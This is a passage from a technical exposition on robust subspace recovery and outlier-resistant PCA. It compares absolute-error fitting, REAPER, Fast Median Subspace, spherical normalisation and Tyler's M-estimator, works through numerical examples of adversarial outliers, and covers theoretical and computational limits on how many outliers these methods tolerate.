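where $P$ projects onto the true line. The left side is the inliers' total resistance and the right side is the outliers' net pull. For a subspace of higher dimension, Lerman and Zhang require the inliers' resistance to exceed the outliers' pull for every possible small rotation. If the pull is greater for even one rotation, the true subspace is not a local minimum.

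### Distance, shared directions and thin inliers

With a lower exponent, an outlier must be farther away to pull the fitted line onto itself, but one that is far enough away still does. If distances are raised to the power $p$, the line passes through an outlier at $(0,R)$ once $R^p$ exceeds 100, so $R$ must exceed 10 for $p=2$, 100 for $p=1$ and 10,000 for $p=\tfrac12$. Lerman and Zhang give an equivalent counterexample in which the outlier stays at distance 1 and the inliers shrink towards the origin. Dividing each point by its length removes this weakness.

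Several shorter outliers can do the same damage if they share a direction, because their lengths add up. With 40 outliers at (0, 2), the squared lengths total 160, enough to turn the PCA line toward them, but the plain lengths total only 80, so the least-absolute-deviations line stays horizontal. With 60 outliers, the plain lengths total 120 and the least-absolute-deviations line turns too, even though 100 of the 160 points are inliers.

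Outliers in different directions can cancel each other's pull. For example, outliers at (5, 5) and (5, −5) pull the horizontal line equally in opposite directions. Lerman and Zhang show how far this cancellation can go in a model where every point has length 1. Some points are spread evenly over the inliers' subspace, some over other subspaces of the same dimension, and the rest over the whole sphere. If the inliers outnumber the points on all the other subspaces combined, the inliers' subspace minimises the sum for any exponent up to 1, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data set grows. This holds even if 99% of the points are scattered over the sphere. For exponents above 1, the minimiser almost always differs from the inliers' subspace if there is even one other subspace.

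The comparison is with all the other subspaces combined because they may be close together. Suppose 40% of the points lie on one line and 30% on each of two others. If those two nearly coincide, either one fits 60% of the data almost perfectly and has a lower total absolute error than the line with the most points. An attacker would choose an arrangement like this over random scatter, so the result for scattered outliers doesn't guarantee protection against poisoning.

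Absolute-error fitting is also vulnerable when the inliers barely extend in some direction. In the earlier three-dimensional example, only four of the 100 inliers lie on the second axis, and an outlier at (0, 0, 2.1) makes the PCA plane include the third axis instead of the second. Absolute-error fitting resists that outlier but not one at (0, 0, 4.1), whose distance from the origin exceeds the four inliers' combined distance of 4. Adding thousands more inliers along the first axis would make no difference.

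Lerman and Zhang show that this can happen even when all points have the same length. Suppose 100 inliers lie on the unit circle in the horizontal plane, all within half a degree of (1, 0, 0), and the outlier is at (0, 0, 1). The distances from the inliers to the vertical plane through (1, 0, 0) and the outlier add up to at most 0.87, while the outlier is at distance 1 from the horizontal plane. The vertical plane therefore has the lower total absolute error, even though it may contain none of the inliers.

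### Why exponents below 1 add local minima

With an exponent $p$ below 1, an outlier must be farther away to capture the fit, but there are many more places for a search to get stuck. If a subspace passes through a data point, turning it away from the point by a small angle $t$ increases the point's distance in proportion to $t$ and its contribution to the sum in proportion to $t^p$. For $p<1$, $t^p$ rises infinitely steeply at $t=0$. The contributions of points off the subspace change only at a finite rate, so they cannot offset this initial rise.

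Lerman and Zhang conclude that, for $p<1$, every $d$-dimensional subspace spanned by the data points it contains is a local minimum. A plane through any two outliers in different directions is therefore a local minimum, however badly it fits the other points. With 1,000 points in general position in three dimensions, there are 499,500 planes that are local minima in this way, one for each pair of points.

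With $p=1$, the line through the outlier at (5, 5) is not a local minimum, so a downhill search can leave it. With $p=\tfrac12$ it is a local minimum, but the dip is so small that a line a quarter of a degree closer to the inliers fits better. Lerman and Zhang say that local minima are not this abundant at $p=1$, but they leave open how many there are and how deep they are.

### REAPER: replacing the search with a convex problem

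Finding the least-absolute-deviations subspace is NP-hard, a result that Lerman, Li and colleagues credit to Clarkson and Woodruff (2015), so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The difficulty is that the set of candidates is not convex, since the average of two projection matrices is generally not a projection matrix. PCA has the same set of candidates, but eigenvectors give its solution directly.

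REAPER, the method that Lerman, McCoy and colleagues introduced in 2012, enlarges the set until it is convex. A projection onto a $d$-dimensional subspace has $d$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. REAPER allows any eigenvalues between 0 and 1, as long as they add up to $d$:

$$\min_P\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-Px_i\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\preceq P\preceq I,\ \ \operatorname{tr}P=d .$$

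This is the smallest convex set that contains all the projections. The solution may have fractional eigenvalues, so a final step takes the span of its top $d$ eigenvectors.

With the outlier at (0, 11), rotating the line from vertical to horizontal first raises the total error from 100 to 100.6, then lowers it to 11, so the vertical line is a local minimum. REAPER removes this local minimum by allowing mixtures of the two projections. A matrix with $a$ and $1-a$ on its diagonal has error $100(1-a)+11a$, which falls steadily as $a$ goes from 0 (vertical) to 1 (horizontal). But REAPER still minimizes the sum of absolute errors, so in this example it also returns the vertical line once $R$ exceeds 100.

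The theorem behind REAPER compares two quantities. The permeance $\mathcal P$ of the inliers is the smallest value that their sum $\sum|u^\top x|$ takes for any unit direction $u$ in the subspace. The alignment $\mathcal A$ measures how strongly the outliers line up. If the inliers lie exactly on the subspace, REAPER recovers it without error whenever

$$\frac{\mathcal P}{4\sqrt d}>\mathcal A .$$

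For the 100 inliers, $\mathcal P=100$, and for a single outlier, $\mathcal A$ equals the outlier's length, so the theorem guarantees recovery up to a length of 25. The true limit is 100 for an outlier at right angles to the inliers. When the inliers are noisy, the theorem bounds the error in terms of their total distance from the subspace.

In one experiment, Lerman and colleagues mixed 32 photographs of one face under different lighting with at least 400 unrelated images and fitted a nine-dimensional subspace. The PCA subspace reproduced new photographs of the face poorly. REAPER did better, and a version that first scaled all the images to the same length did best. More than 90% of the images were outliers, but they were varied, and nobody had chosen them to mislead the fit.

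### Fast Median Subspace: repeated weighted PCA

REAPER works with a full $D\times D$ matrix, which is expensive when $D$ is large. Lerman and Maunu (2014), in *Fast, Robust and Non-convex Subspace Recovery*, return to the original problem and search among subspaces directly. Their algorithm, Fast Median Subspace, is a form of iteratively reweighted least squares, which replaces a hard fit with a series of weighted squared-error fits:

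1. Centre the data, preferably at the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data), and start from the PCA subspace.
2. Measure each point's distance to the current subspace.
3. Give each point the weight $1/\max(\text{distance},\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.
4. Find the top $d$ eigenvectors of $\sum_i w_ix_ix_i^\top$, where $w_i$ is the weight of $x_i$. Their span is the new subspace.
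5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the subspace stops changing.

The weights work because dividing a squared distance by the distance leaves the distance. The number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the subspace passes through a data point. Each round takes time proportional to $NDd$, compared with $ND^2$ for the iterative solver that Lerman, McCoy and colleagues designed for REAPER.

With the outlier at (5, 5), the search starts from the PCA line, which is tilted 13.3 degrees. The inliers are 0.23 from this line and the outlier is 3.7 from it, so each inlier gets about 16 times the outlier's weight. The next three fits have tilts of 0.89, 0.045 and 0.002 degrees. The tilt soon shrinks by a factor of about 20 per round.

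With the outlier at (0, 11), the search fails. PCA starts it on the vertical line, where the outlier has distance 0 and therefore a very large weight, $1/\epsilon$, while each inlier has weight 1. Every later fit returns the vertical line, although the horizontal line's total error is only 11% of the vertical line's. The search also fails with an outlier at (1, 30), which is not at a right angle to the inliers. In this example, starting from PCA lowers the threshold for an outlier at right angles from 100 back to 10.

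Lerman and Maunu advise against random starts because a start too close to a weaker subspace of outliers can end in a local minimum. In their tests on data with such a subspace, starting from PCA led to the stronger subspace. A PCA start is sensible when the points have similar lengths, but one long outlier can make it the worst possible start.

### The 2025 convergence theorem

For years, the general theory of Fast Median Subspace guaranteed only convergence to a stationary point, which could be a poor local minimum. In 2025, Lerman, Li and colleagues proved that a modified version converges to the true subspace from any starting point if the data meets certain conditions. As it runs, the gap between its total error and that of the true subspace shrinks at least geometrically.

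The modification, dynamic smoothing, sets $\epsilon$ in every round to a chosen quantile $\gamma$ of the current distances, but never lets it increase. Suppose the outlier is at (0, 5) and the search starts on the vertical line. A tiny fixed $\epsilon$ would give the outlier a huge weight and keep the search on that line. With dynamic smoothing, $\epsilon$ starts at 1 because nearly all the distances are 1. Every point then has weight 1, so the next fit is ordinary PCA, which finds the horizontal line.

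The theorem assumes that the inliers lie exactly on a $d$-dimensional subspace. Its other conditions are, in outline:

- The quantile $\gamma$ is at most half the share of inliers, and no other $d$-dimensional subspace contains a share $\gamma$ of the data, even when combined with a lower-dimensional part of the true subspace.
- The permeance of the inliers exceeds the strongest pull that the outliers could exert on any subspace, by a factor of at least $3\sqrt d$.
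- The inliers' distances to any subspace are not too uneven, and too many outliers do not crowd close to any one subspace.
- Every sufficiently large subset of the inliers has much more squared length in its weakest direction than all the outliers have in their strongest.

The last condition again depends on squared length. With the constants that Lerman, Li and colleagues use in their illustrations, it holds for an outlier at $(0,R)$ only if $R$ is below about 0.94, so the outlier must be shorter than an inlier. This is stricter than the example requires, because the algorithm finds the horizontal line from every start as long as $R$ is below 10. That line remains the best fit until $R=100$, but when $R$ is between 10 and 100, the algorithm fails to find it from a PCA start, even with dynamic smoothing.

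The analyst must also choose $\gamma$ without knowing the share of inliers. Lerman, Li and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge or cross-validation. Their proof for randomly scattered Gaussian outliers requires on the order of $D^3\log D$ points, which is several million for $D=100$ before any constant factor, though they do not claim that so many are necessary. They report that the algorithm works with noisy inliers in practice, but leave the proof to future work.

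They also consider outliers that an adversary may place anywhere on the unit sphere, with Gaussian inliers making up more than 80% of the data. For inliers of a fixed scale, the last three conditions then hold with high probability if the inlier-to-outlier ratio exceeds a constant multiple of $d$. The outliers must be restricted to the sphere because a single sufficiently long outlier could otherwise violate the last condition.

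## Normalising data to the unit sphere

Under absolute error, a single outlier can still capture the fitted line if it is far enough away. Spherical normalisation removes distance from the fit altogether. It divides each centred data point by its length,

$$\tilde x=\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

which puts every point on the sphere of radius 1, so only its direction counts. The inliers stay on their subspace, because a subspace contains every multiple of each of its points. The normalised points normally serve only for the fit. As Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2018), in *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix*, explain, analysts usually project the original points onto the fitted subspace afterwards, so an outlier's distance still raises its anomaly score.

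### The 101 points on the sphere

The 100 inliers at (±1, 0) already have length 1, so they don't move. The outlier at (0, $R$) moves to (0, 1), however large $R$ is. The eigenvalues for PCA are now 100 and 1, so the fitted line stays horizontal. Minimising absolute error gives the same line, with a total error of 1, compared with 100 for the vertical line.

After normalisation, moving an outlier farther from the origin has no effect, so an adversary has to add more outliers instead. With $k$ outliers on the vertical axis, the eigenvalues are 100 and $k$, so the adversary needs more than 100 outliers to turn the fitted line to the vertical. These can be copies of one point or lie at different heights, above or below the origin.

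Squared and absolute error still behave differently on the normalised data. The outlier at (5, 5) moves to (0.71, 0.71), where it tilts the PCA line by 0.29 degrees instead of 13.3. Fifty outliers in that direction bring the tilt back to 13.3 degrees, because their squared lengths add up to 50, the squared length of the original point at (5, 5). The least-absolute-deviations line stays horizontal with either one outlier or fifty.

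### Spherical PCA

Spherical PCA is ordinary PCA on normalised data. *Generalized Spherical Principal Component Analysis* (2023) credits it to Marden and to Locantore and colleagues, who proposed it independently in 1999. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, computes the eigenvectors of

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top}{\|x_i-\hat\mu\|^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is a robust estimate of the centre. The method needs no iteration beyond finding that centre, so it costs little more than PCA.

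Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that this matrix has the same eigenvectors as the ordinary covariance matrix, in the same order, when the data follow an elliptical distribution (one whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids). Spherical PCA therefore finds the same subspace as ordinary PCA, given enough clean data from such a distribution. The matrix's influence function depends on an outlier's direction but not its length.

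*Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) gives the matrix a breakdown point of about one half, or of one if the centre is fixed in advance. These figures overstate its robustness for anomaly detection, because breakdown of a covariance matrix usually means that outliers can make an eigenvalue arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero, whereas a detector depends on the directions of the eigenvectors. In the earlier three-dimensional example, 96 inliers lie on the first axis and four on the second. Adding five outliers on the third axis, less than 5% of the data, gives eigenvalues of 96, 4 and 5, so the fitted plane includes the third axis instead of the second.

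### Spherized geodesic gradient descent

Spherical PCA gets close to the inliers' subspace but generally doesn't recover it exactly, as the tilt of 0.29 degrees shows. Maunu and Lerman use it as the starting point for a second method, which minimises absolute error on the normalised data. For a subspace $L$, the quantity to minimise is

$$F(L)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_i-P_Lx_i\|}{\|x_i\|}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sin\angle(x_i,L).$$

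The distance from a point to $L$, divided by the point's length, is the sine of the angle between them, so each point contributes at most 1. Their algorithm, spherized geodesic gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Normalise the data and take the spherical PCA subspace as the first $L$.
2. Compute the direction in which turning $L$ lowers $F$ fastest. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis of $L$, this direction is

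$$-\nabla F=\sum_{\tilde x_i\notin L}\frac{\tilde x_i-P_L\tilde x_i}{\|\tilde x_i-P_L\tilde x_i\|}\,\tilde x_i^\top V .$$

3. Rotate $L$ a short way in that direction along a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight path among subspaces.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller steps.

In the plane, each point off the line pulls the line towards itself with a force equal to the cosine of the angle between them. With the outlier at (5, 5), the search starts at a tilt of 0.29 degrees, where the inliers pull the line back towards the horizontal with a force of almost 100 and the outlier pulls it the other way with a force of 0.71. The inliers' pull does not weaken as the line approaches the horizontal, so steps of a fixed size would keep overshooting.

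Maunu and Lerman make the $k$-th step proportional to $1/\sqrt k$. The error then falls at the same rate, so each additional correct decimal place takes about 100 times as many steps. A schedule that holds the step size constant within each stage and cuts it between stages converges linearly, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per stage, but needs stronger conditions on the data. One step takes time proportional to $NDd$, the same order as a round of Fast Median Subspace.

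### How many outliers the method can withstand

The guarantee compares the outliers' contribution to the gradient with the inliers' contribution. Each outlier adds a term of size $\cos\angle(x,L)$, which is at most 1, so the total contribution of $N_{\text{out}}$ outliers has size at most $N_{\text{out}}$, wherever the adversary places them.

The inliers' pull depends on how evenly they fill their subspace. Let $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\sum\tilde x\tilde x^\top$ over the inliers, within the true subspace. The smallest, $\lambda_d$, is the sum of the inliers' squared components along the direction in that subspace where this sum is lowest. Maunu and Lerman show that if $L$ is within an angle $\gamma$ of the true subspace, the inliers' pull back toward it is at least $\lambda_d\cos\gamma$.

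Each normalised inlier has squared length 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $N_{\text{in}}$ and the largest is at least $N_{\text{in}}/d$. Maunu and Lerman define the spherical condition number as

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}.$$

It is 1 if the inliers fill every direction equally, and 24 in the example with 96 inliers on one axis and four on the other. Dividing the bound on $\lambda_1$ by $\kappa$ gives

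$$\lambda_d\ \ge\ \frac{N_{\text{in}}}{d\,\kappa}.$$

The inliers out-pull any outliers everywhere within the angle $\gamma$ if $\cos\gamma\,N_{\text{in}}/(d\kappa)>N_{\text{out}}$, or equivalently

$$\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}}>\frac{d\,\kappa}{\cos\gamma}.$$

The search must also start within that angle. By a second result in the same paper, spherical PCA achieves this if the ratio exceeds $\sqrt2\,d\kappa/\sin\gamma$. A wider angle makes the start easier to guarantee but weakens the inliers' pull at the edge. The two requirements coincide when $\tan\gamma=\sqrt2$, an angle of 54.7 degrees, and both then become

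$$\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{N_{\text{out}}}>\sqrt3\,d\,\kappa .$$

Maunu and Lerman state the result about initialisation only for angles below 45 degrees, so one step needs a small additional argument. A standard bound on how far eigenvectors can move provides it, placing the spherical PCA subspace within 18 degrees of the true one when the ratio exceeds $\sqrt3\,d\kappa$.

For the 100 inliers on a line, $d=\kappa=1$, and the theorem guarantees exact recovery with up to 57 outliers in any positions, though the horizontal line remains the best fit with up to 99. If the inliers fill a ten-dimensional subspace evenly, the ratio of inliers to outliers must exceed 17.3, so at most about 5.5% of the data can be outliers. With $\kappa=3$, the limit falls to 1.9%.

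Linear convergence requires the inliers to be in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent, and the ratio to exceed

$$\Big(9+\frac{8(d-1)}{N_{\text{out}}}\Big)\sqrt3\,d\,\kappa .$$

Maunu and Lerman print 7 in place of the 9, but the inequality they rearrange gives 9.

These thresholds are for the worst-case placement. If the inliers come from a Gaussian distribution within the subspace and the outliers from one in the whole space, and neither favours any direction, the method works at any fixed ratio of inliers to outliers once there is enough data. If the inliers are slightly noisy, the theory guarantees only that, under a stricter condition, any local minimum near the true subspace lies very close to it.

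### Tyler's M-estimator: normalisation that adapts

Spherical PCA normalises once, and outliers that share a direction keep their full weight. In 1987 David Tyler introduced an estimator that repeats the normalisation and changes its measure of length each time. Starting from any positive definite matrix $\Sigma_0$, it computes

$$\Sigma_{k+1}=\frac{1}{c_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}x_i},$$

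where $c_k$ scales the result so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. If $\Sigma_0$ is the identity matrix, the denominator in the first round is $\|x_i\|^2$ and the result is the spherical PCA matrix. In later rounds, the denominator is small for points along directions where $\Sigma_k$ is large, and large for points along directions where $\Sigma_k$ is small. Well-populated directions therefore gain weight from round to round. Doubling the length of any data point changes nothing, because numerator and denominator both quadruple.

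With the same 100 inliers and 50 outliers at 45 degrees to the horizontal, the first round gives the spherical PCA line, tilted by 13.3 degrees. The next three rounds reduce the tilt to 7.0, 3.6 and 1.8 degrees, and it keeps roughly halving towards zero.

Zhang (2012), in *Robust subspace recovery by Tyler's M-estimator*, explains this rate. After a change of coordinates that balances the inliers and the outliers separately, each round multiplies the ratio between the weakest eigenvalue on the inliers' side and the strongest on the outliers' side by at least

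$$\delta=\frac{N_{\text{in}}/d}{N_{\text{out}}/(D-d)} .$$

In the example, $\delta=2$. Whenever $\delta$ is above 1, the ratio grows without limit and the matrix collapses onto the inliers' subspace. $\delta$ is above 1 when inliers make up more than $d/D$ of the data. For a ten-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, just over 10% is enough, far less than the roughly 95% that the gradient method's guarantee requires.

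However, Zhang's theorem assumes that the inliers are in general position, and that the outliers are too after projection onto the $D-d$ directions perpendicular to the true subspace. If there are at least two such directions, no two outliers may lie on the same line through the origin, so an attacker can violate the condition by inserting the same point twice.

#### The phase transition

Zhang's theorem left open what happens at exactly $\delta=1$. In June 2026, Lerman and Zhang (2026), in *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery*, proved that the estimator recovers the subspace there too, and they replaced general position with a weaker condition. Their theorem requires $\delta\ge1$ and a true subspace $L_*$ that holds more points per dimension than any other proper subspace $L$:

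$$\frac{\text{points in }L}{\dim L}<\frac{\text{points in }L_*}{d}.$$

Recovery then works from any starting matrix. When $\delta<1$, worst-case recovery is believed to be computationally intractable. If, in addition, every subspace holds less than its proportional share of the data, Tyler's estimator converges to a full-rank matrix and doesn't single out a subspace.

Suppose 100 inliers lie on the horizontal axis and 100 outliers point in 100 different directions. Then $\delta=1$, and the new theorem guarantees that the estimator finds the horizontal line. If the 100 outliers all lie on the vertical axis, $\delta$ is still 1, but the two lines contain the same number of points, so no method can tell from the data which one holds the inliers.

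Some adversarial outliers still violate the density condition. Suppose 1,000 inliers in general position fill a ten-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, at 100 points per dimension. Adding a thousand outliers in general position would do no harm. Adding 101 outliers on a single line instead would give that line 101 points per dimension, more than the true subspace has. The theorem then applies to the outliers' line, and the estimator converges to a matrix whose range is that line. Any subspace built from the matrix's leading eigenvectors includes the line and gives all 101 outliers a score of 0, although they make up only 9% of the data.

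This attack is impossible if the inliers are in general position and outnumber the outliers by more than $d$ to 1, because then no placement of the outliers violates the density condition.

The threshold $\delta\ge1$ can be too strict in practice. Lerman and Zhang (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Subspace-Constrained Tyler's Estimator*, call it unreasonable for working out the geometry between two camera views, where $D=9$ and $d=8$, because it allows at most one outlier in nine points. Their variant of Tyler's estimator uses the known dimension $d$. In each round it keeps the top $d$ eigenvalues and replaces all the others with a fraction of their average, which suppresses the directions outside the current subspace. It can recover the true subspace even when $\delta$ is below 1, but only if it starts close enough to it and meets further conditions on how the inliers spread and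 the outliers align.

### A misplaced centre

All of these results assume that the centre is known. In practice, analysts estimate it from the contaminated data, and a bad estimate can undo the benefit of normalisation. If the outlier is at (0, 1010), the mean is (0, 10), and subtracting it moves the inliers to (±1, −10). After normalisation, the eigenvalues are about 1 horizontally and 100 vertically, so spherical PCA returns the vertical line, and the single outlier again determines the fit.

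The usual remedy is the spatial median, also called the geometric median. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) proves that it is the true centre of an elliptically symmetric distribution, but outliers on one side still pull it towards them. The single outlier at (0, 1010) moves it by only 0.01. Fifty outliers there move it to (0, 0.58), and from that centre the horizontal and vertical eigenvalues are both 75, so any further outlier turns the line. With the true centre, it would take more than 100 outliers to turn it.

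Raymaekers and Rousseeuw suggest starting from the spatial median and then repeatedly averaging the half of the data closest to the current centre. In this example the distant outliers drop out of the average, and the centre returns to the horizontal axis.

### Subspaces away from the origin

If the inliers lie on a flat that doesn't pass through the origin, the data must be centred at a point on that flat before normalising. Maunu and Lerman point out that neither the mean nor the geometric median generally lies on the flat when the outliers are adversarial, and that normalising around a bad centre may distort the data further.

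Maunu and Lerman replace the data with the differences $x_i-x_j$ between all pairs of points. The difference between two inliers always lies in the parallel subspace through the origin, so there is no centre to estimate. But a difference is clean only if both points are inliers. With 90% inliers, only about 81% of the differences are clean, and the inlier-to-outlier ratio falls from 9 to about 4.3. To compensate, they triple the ratio that their guarantee requires, to $3\sqrt3\,d\kappa$, where $\kappa$ now describes the inliers' differences. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of points, since 10,000 points give about 50 million differences.

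In 2025, Lerman and colleagues introduced an affine version of Fast Median Subspace that avoids the pairs by updating both the subspace and the centre, a weighted mean, in each iteration. It does not normalise the data, and the convergence proof covers only starting points close enough to the true affine subspace.

### Lost lengths and magnified noise

Normalisation also discards lengths that could have helped. Suppose 150 faulty readings lie near the origin, at (0, 0.1), alongside the usual 100 inliers. PCA gives the horizontal direction an eigenvalue of 100 and the vertical one 1.5, so it finds the right line, as does minimising absolute error. After normalisation the eigenvalues are 100 and 150, so PCA picks the vertical line through the outliers instead. Maunu and Lerman acknowledge that normalising can worsen their bounds when the inliers are much larger than the outliers.

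Lengths also help an analyst choose $d$. *Robust signal dimension estimation via SURE* (2022) notes that normalisation compresses the range of the eigenvalues, which makes signal harder to distinguish from noise. For elliptical data in two dimensions, a variance ratio of 100:1 shrinks to 10:1.

Noise changes a point's direction most when the point is near the centre. An upward error of 0.01 turns an inlier at (1, 0) by about half a degree, but it turns one at (0.01, 0) by 45 degrees, and after normalisation both points have equal weight. *Robust Orthogonal Complement Principal Component Analysis* describes an extreme case. Two points lie at (±1, 0), and the others lie just above or below the horizontal axis, mostly near the origin, with the directions of all the points evenly spaced around it. PCA finds the horizontal axis, but spherical PCA finds no dominant direction. If two more points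 are added directly above and below the origin, spherical PCA returns the vertical axis.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw tested alternatives to full normalisation that leave the half of the data nearest the centre unchanged and shrink or discard the rest. They simulated 100 points in ten dimensions, with 20% or 40% of them placed as outliers at a single point along the direction of least variance. Full normalisation had a large bias. The best method overall gradually reduced the weight of points beyond the median distance to zero. These results measure error in the whole covariance matrix, including error from compressed eigenvalues. That compression doesn't affect a reconstruction-based detector, so full normalisation's disadvantage may be smaller in anomaly detection.

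They also analysed five measurements from 76 healthy people and 33 people with diabetes, treating those with diabetes as outliers. Ordinary PCA did not separate the groups on an outlier map. PCA with one of the modified covariance matrices flagged most of the people with diabetes.

### Uneven and curved data

Normalising can make PCA lose a direction that only a few long inliers represent. Suppose 99 inliers lie at (1, 0, 0) and one at (0, 9.95, 0), so the total squared length along each axis of their plane is 99. With two outliers at (0, 0, 1), the eigenvalues are 99, 99 and 2, and PCA fits the correct plane. After normalisation they are 99, 1 and 2, and the fitted plane contains the outliers' axis instead of the second inlier axis. Maunu and Lerman use a similar arrangement of inliers to show that equal variance in every direction does not guarantee robustness. Here $\kappa$ is 99, so a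 detector whose normal data includes a rare but large pattern, such as an annual peak in demand, may lose that pattern when it normalises.

Normalisation keeps data within a subspace, because a subspace contains every multiple of its points, but it generally changes the shape of curved data. If normal readings follow the parabola $(t,t^2)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, normalisation moves them all onto an arc of the unit circle. The reading (0.5, 0.5) lies off the parabola, but it has the same direction as the normal reading (1, 1), so the two become the same point. An autoencoder trained on normalised inputs cannot distinguish them, even though learning curved patterns is the main reason to use one. Normalising the latent codes instead lets the encoder flatten the curve first.

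## How many adversarial outliers a linear method can tolerate

For a ten-dimensional subspace, the guarantee for spherized gradient descent allows at most about 5.5% outliers, while the median tolerates up to half. A better algorithm could close some of this gap, but beyond a certain number of outliers, the data no longer determine which subspace is the right one, so no algorithm can reliably identify it. Well before that point, finding the right subspace may take any algorithm too long.

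### When the data determine the subspace

Suppose the inliers lie exactly on a $d$-dimensional subspace $L_*$ and are in general position (any $d$ of them linearly independent). Maunu and Lerman show that $L_*$ then contains more of the $N$ data points than any other $d$-dimensional subspace, provided that

$$N_{\text{out}}<\frac{N-d+1}{2}.$$

Any $d$-dimensional subspace other than $L_*$ shares at most $d-1$ dimensions with $L_*$, so it contains at most $d-1$ inliers. Even if it contains every outlier, it contains at most $N_{\text{out}}+d-1$ points. $L_*$ contains $N_{\text{in}}$ points, so it contains more than any other $d$-dimensional subspace if $N_{\text{in}}>N_{\text{out}}+d-1$. Substituting $N_{\text{in}}=N-N_{\text{out}}$ gives the bound.

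With 1,000 points and $d=10$, the bound allows 495 outliers. $L_*$ then contains 505 points, and no other $d$-dimensional subspace contains more than 504. With more outliers than the bound allows, no method can succeed on every data set. An adversary can pick a second subspace that shares $d-1$ inliers with $L_*$ and place the outliers in general position within it. Once $N_{\text{out}}=N_{\text{in}}-d+1$, the two subspaces contain the same number of points, arranged in the same way, so the true one cannot be identified from the data.

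Scattered outliers are far less harmful. If no subspace except $L_*$ contains more than $d$ points, then $d+1$ inliers are enough to identify $L_*$. For $d=10$, 11 inliers are enough regardless of the number of outliers.

The limit falls sharply when the inliers bunch together. Suppose 1,000 inliers occupy ten axes, with 100 at the same point on each, and an adversary puts 100 identical outliers on an eleventh axis. Any ten of the eleven groups span a ten-dimensional subspace containing 1,000 points, so eleven subspaces fit equally well, although only 9% of the points are outliers. In general, when $N_{\text{in}}$ inliers are split evenly among $d$ axes in this way, $N_{\text{in}}/d$ identical outliers, or $1/(d+1)$ of all points, are enough to make the answer ambiguous.

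In *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010) state that no algorithm can separate inliers from outliers at or above that share without stronger assumptions, and one of them gave this example as support. Maunu and Lerman reject the argument because a more uneven distribution of inliers can make the limit as low as one likes, as in the earlier example of a plane with all but one of its inliers on a single line. If 1,000 inliers span ten dimensions, with 991 on the first axis and one on each of the other nine, two outliers on an eleventh axis are enough for a wrong ten-dimensional subspace to contain the most points.

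Their general rule uses the number of inliers outside each $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace of $L_*$. If $c$ is the smallest such number, the data determine $L_*$ as long as there are fewer than $c$ outliers. For 1,000 inliers in ten dimensions, $c$ is 991 in general position, 100 when the inliers are divided equally among ten axes, and 1 in the lopsided case.

### The computational barrier

Checking every candidate subspace is hopeless even for modest data, since 1,000 points contain about $2.6\times10^{23}$ different sets of ten. Hardt and Moitra (2013), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery*, give a fast alternative with the same threshold as Tyler's M-estimator. It works when inliers make up more than $d/D$ of the data, which is an inlier-to-outlier ratio above $d/(D-d)$. Their algorithm, RandomizedFind, has three steps:

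1. Draw $D$ data points at random.
2. If they are linearly independent, draw again.
3. Otherwise, find a weighted sum of them that equals zero. The points with non-zero weights are inliers, and their span is the subspace.

A sample of $D$ points contains more than $d$ inliers on average, and any $d+1$ vectors in a $d$-dimensional subspace are linearly dependent. The expected number of samples the algorithm draws grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the algorithm relies on the outliers being in general position, so that they can't be part of a linear dependence. Two copies of the same outlier make it fail, because their difference is zero, which is a linear dependence, and the algorithm returns the outlier's line.

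Hardt and Moitra also give evidence that no fast algorithm can work with a smaller share of inliers. Their evidence relies on the Small-Set Expansion problem, which is to distinguish between two kinds of network in which every node has the same number of links. In one kind, some small group of nodes keeps nearly all its links within the group. In the other, every small group sends nearly all its links outside. Raghavendra and Steurer conjectured in 2010 that no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish the two. Gao, Shan and colleagues still treated this as a conjecture in December 2025, in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*. A problem is "Small-Set-Expansion hard" if a fast algorithm for it would also solve the network problem and so refute the conjecture.

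Hardt and Moitra connect the two problems by giving every node its own coordinate axis. Each link becomes a data point with random values on the axes of the two nodes it joins and zeros elsewhere. A network of 1,000 nodes with ten links each becomes 5,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. If the nodes in a group of 100 have 98% of their links with each other, the group has 490 internal links, and the points for those links all lie in the 100-dimensional subspace spanned by the group's axes. They make up 9.8% of the data, just under $d/D=10\%$. In a network without such a group, every 100-dimensional subspace contains a far smaller share. An algorithm that could find subspaces holding slightly less than $d/D$ of the data would therefore detect the group.

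The barrier $d/(D-d)$ is highest when the subspace has only one dimension fewer than the whole space, so that $D-d=1$ and the ratio equals $d$. Hardt and Moitra credit Khachiyan (1995) with a proof for this case that does not depend on the Small-Set Expansion conjecture. It shows that finding a subspace containing a share $(1-\varepsilon)\,d/(d+1)$ of the points is NP-hard.

An adversary can create the same situation in a space of any dimension by putting all the outliers on one line through the origin. The inliers' subspace and that line together span only $d+1$ dimensions, so the remaining dimensions contain no data that an algorithm could use. For a ten-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, the barrier rises from 0.11 inliers per outlier to 10, and the tolerable share of outliers falls from 90% to 9%.

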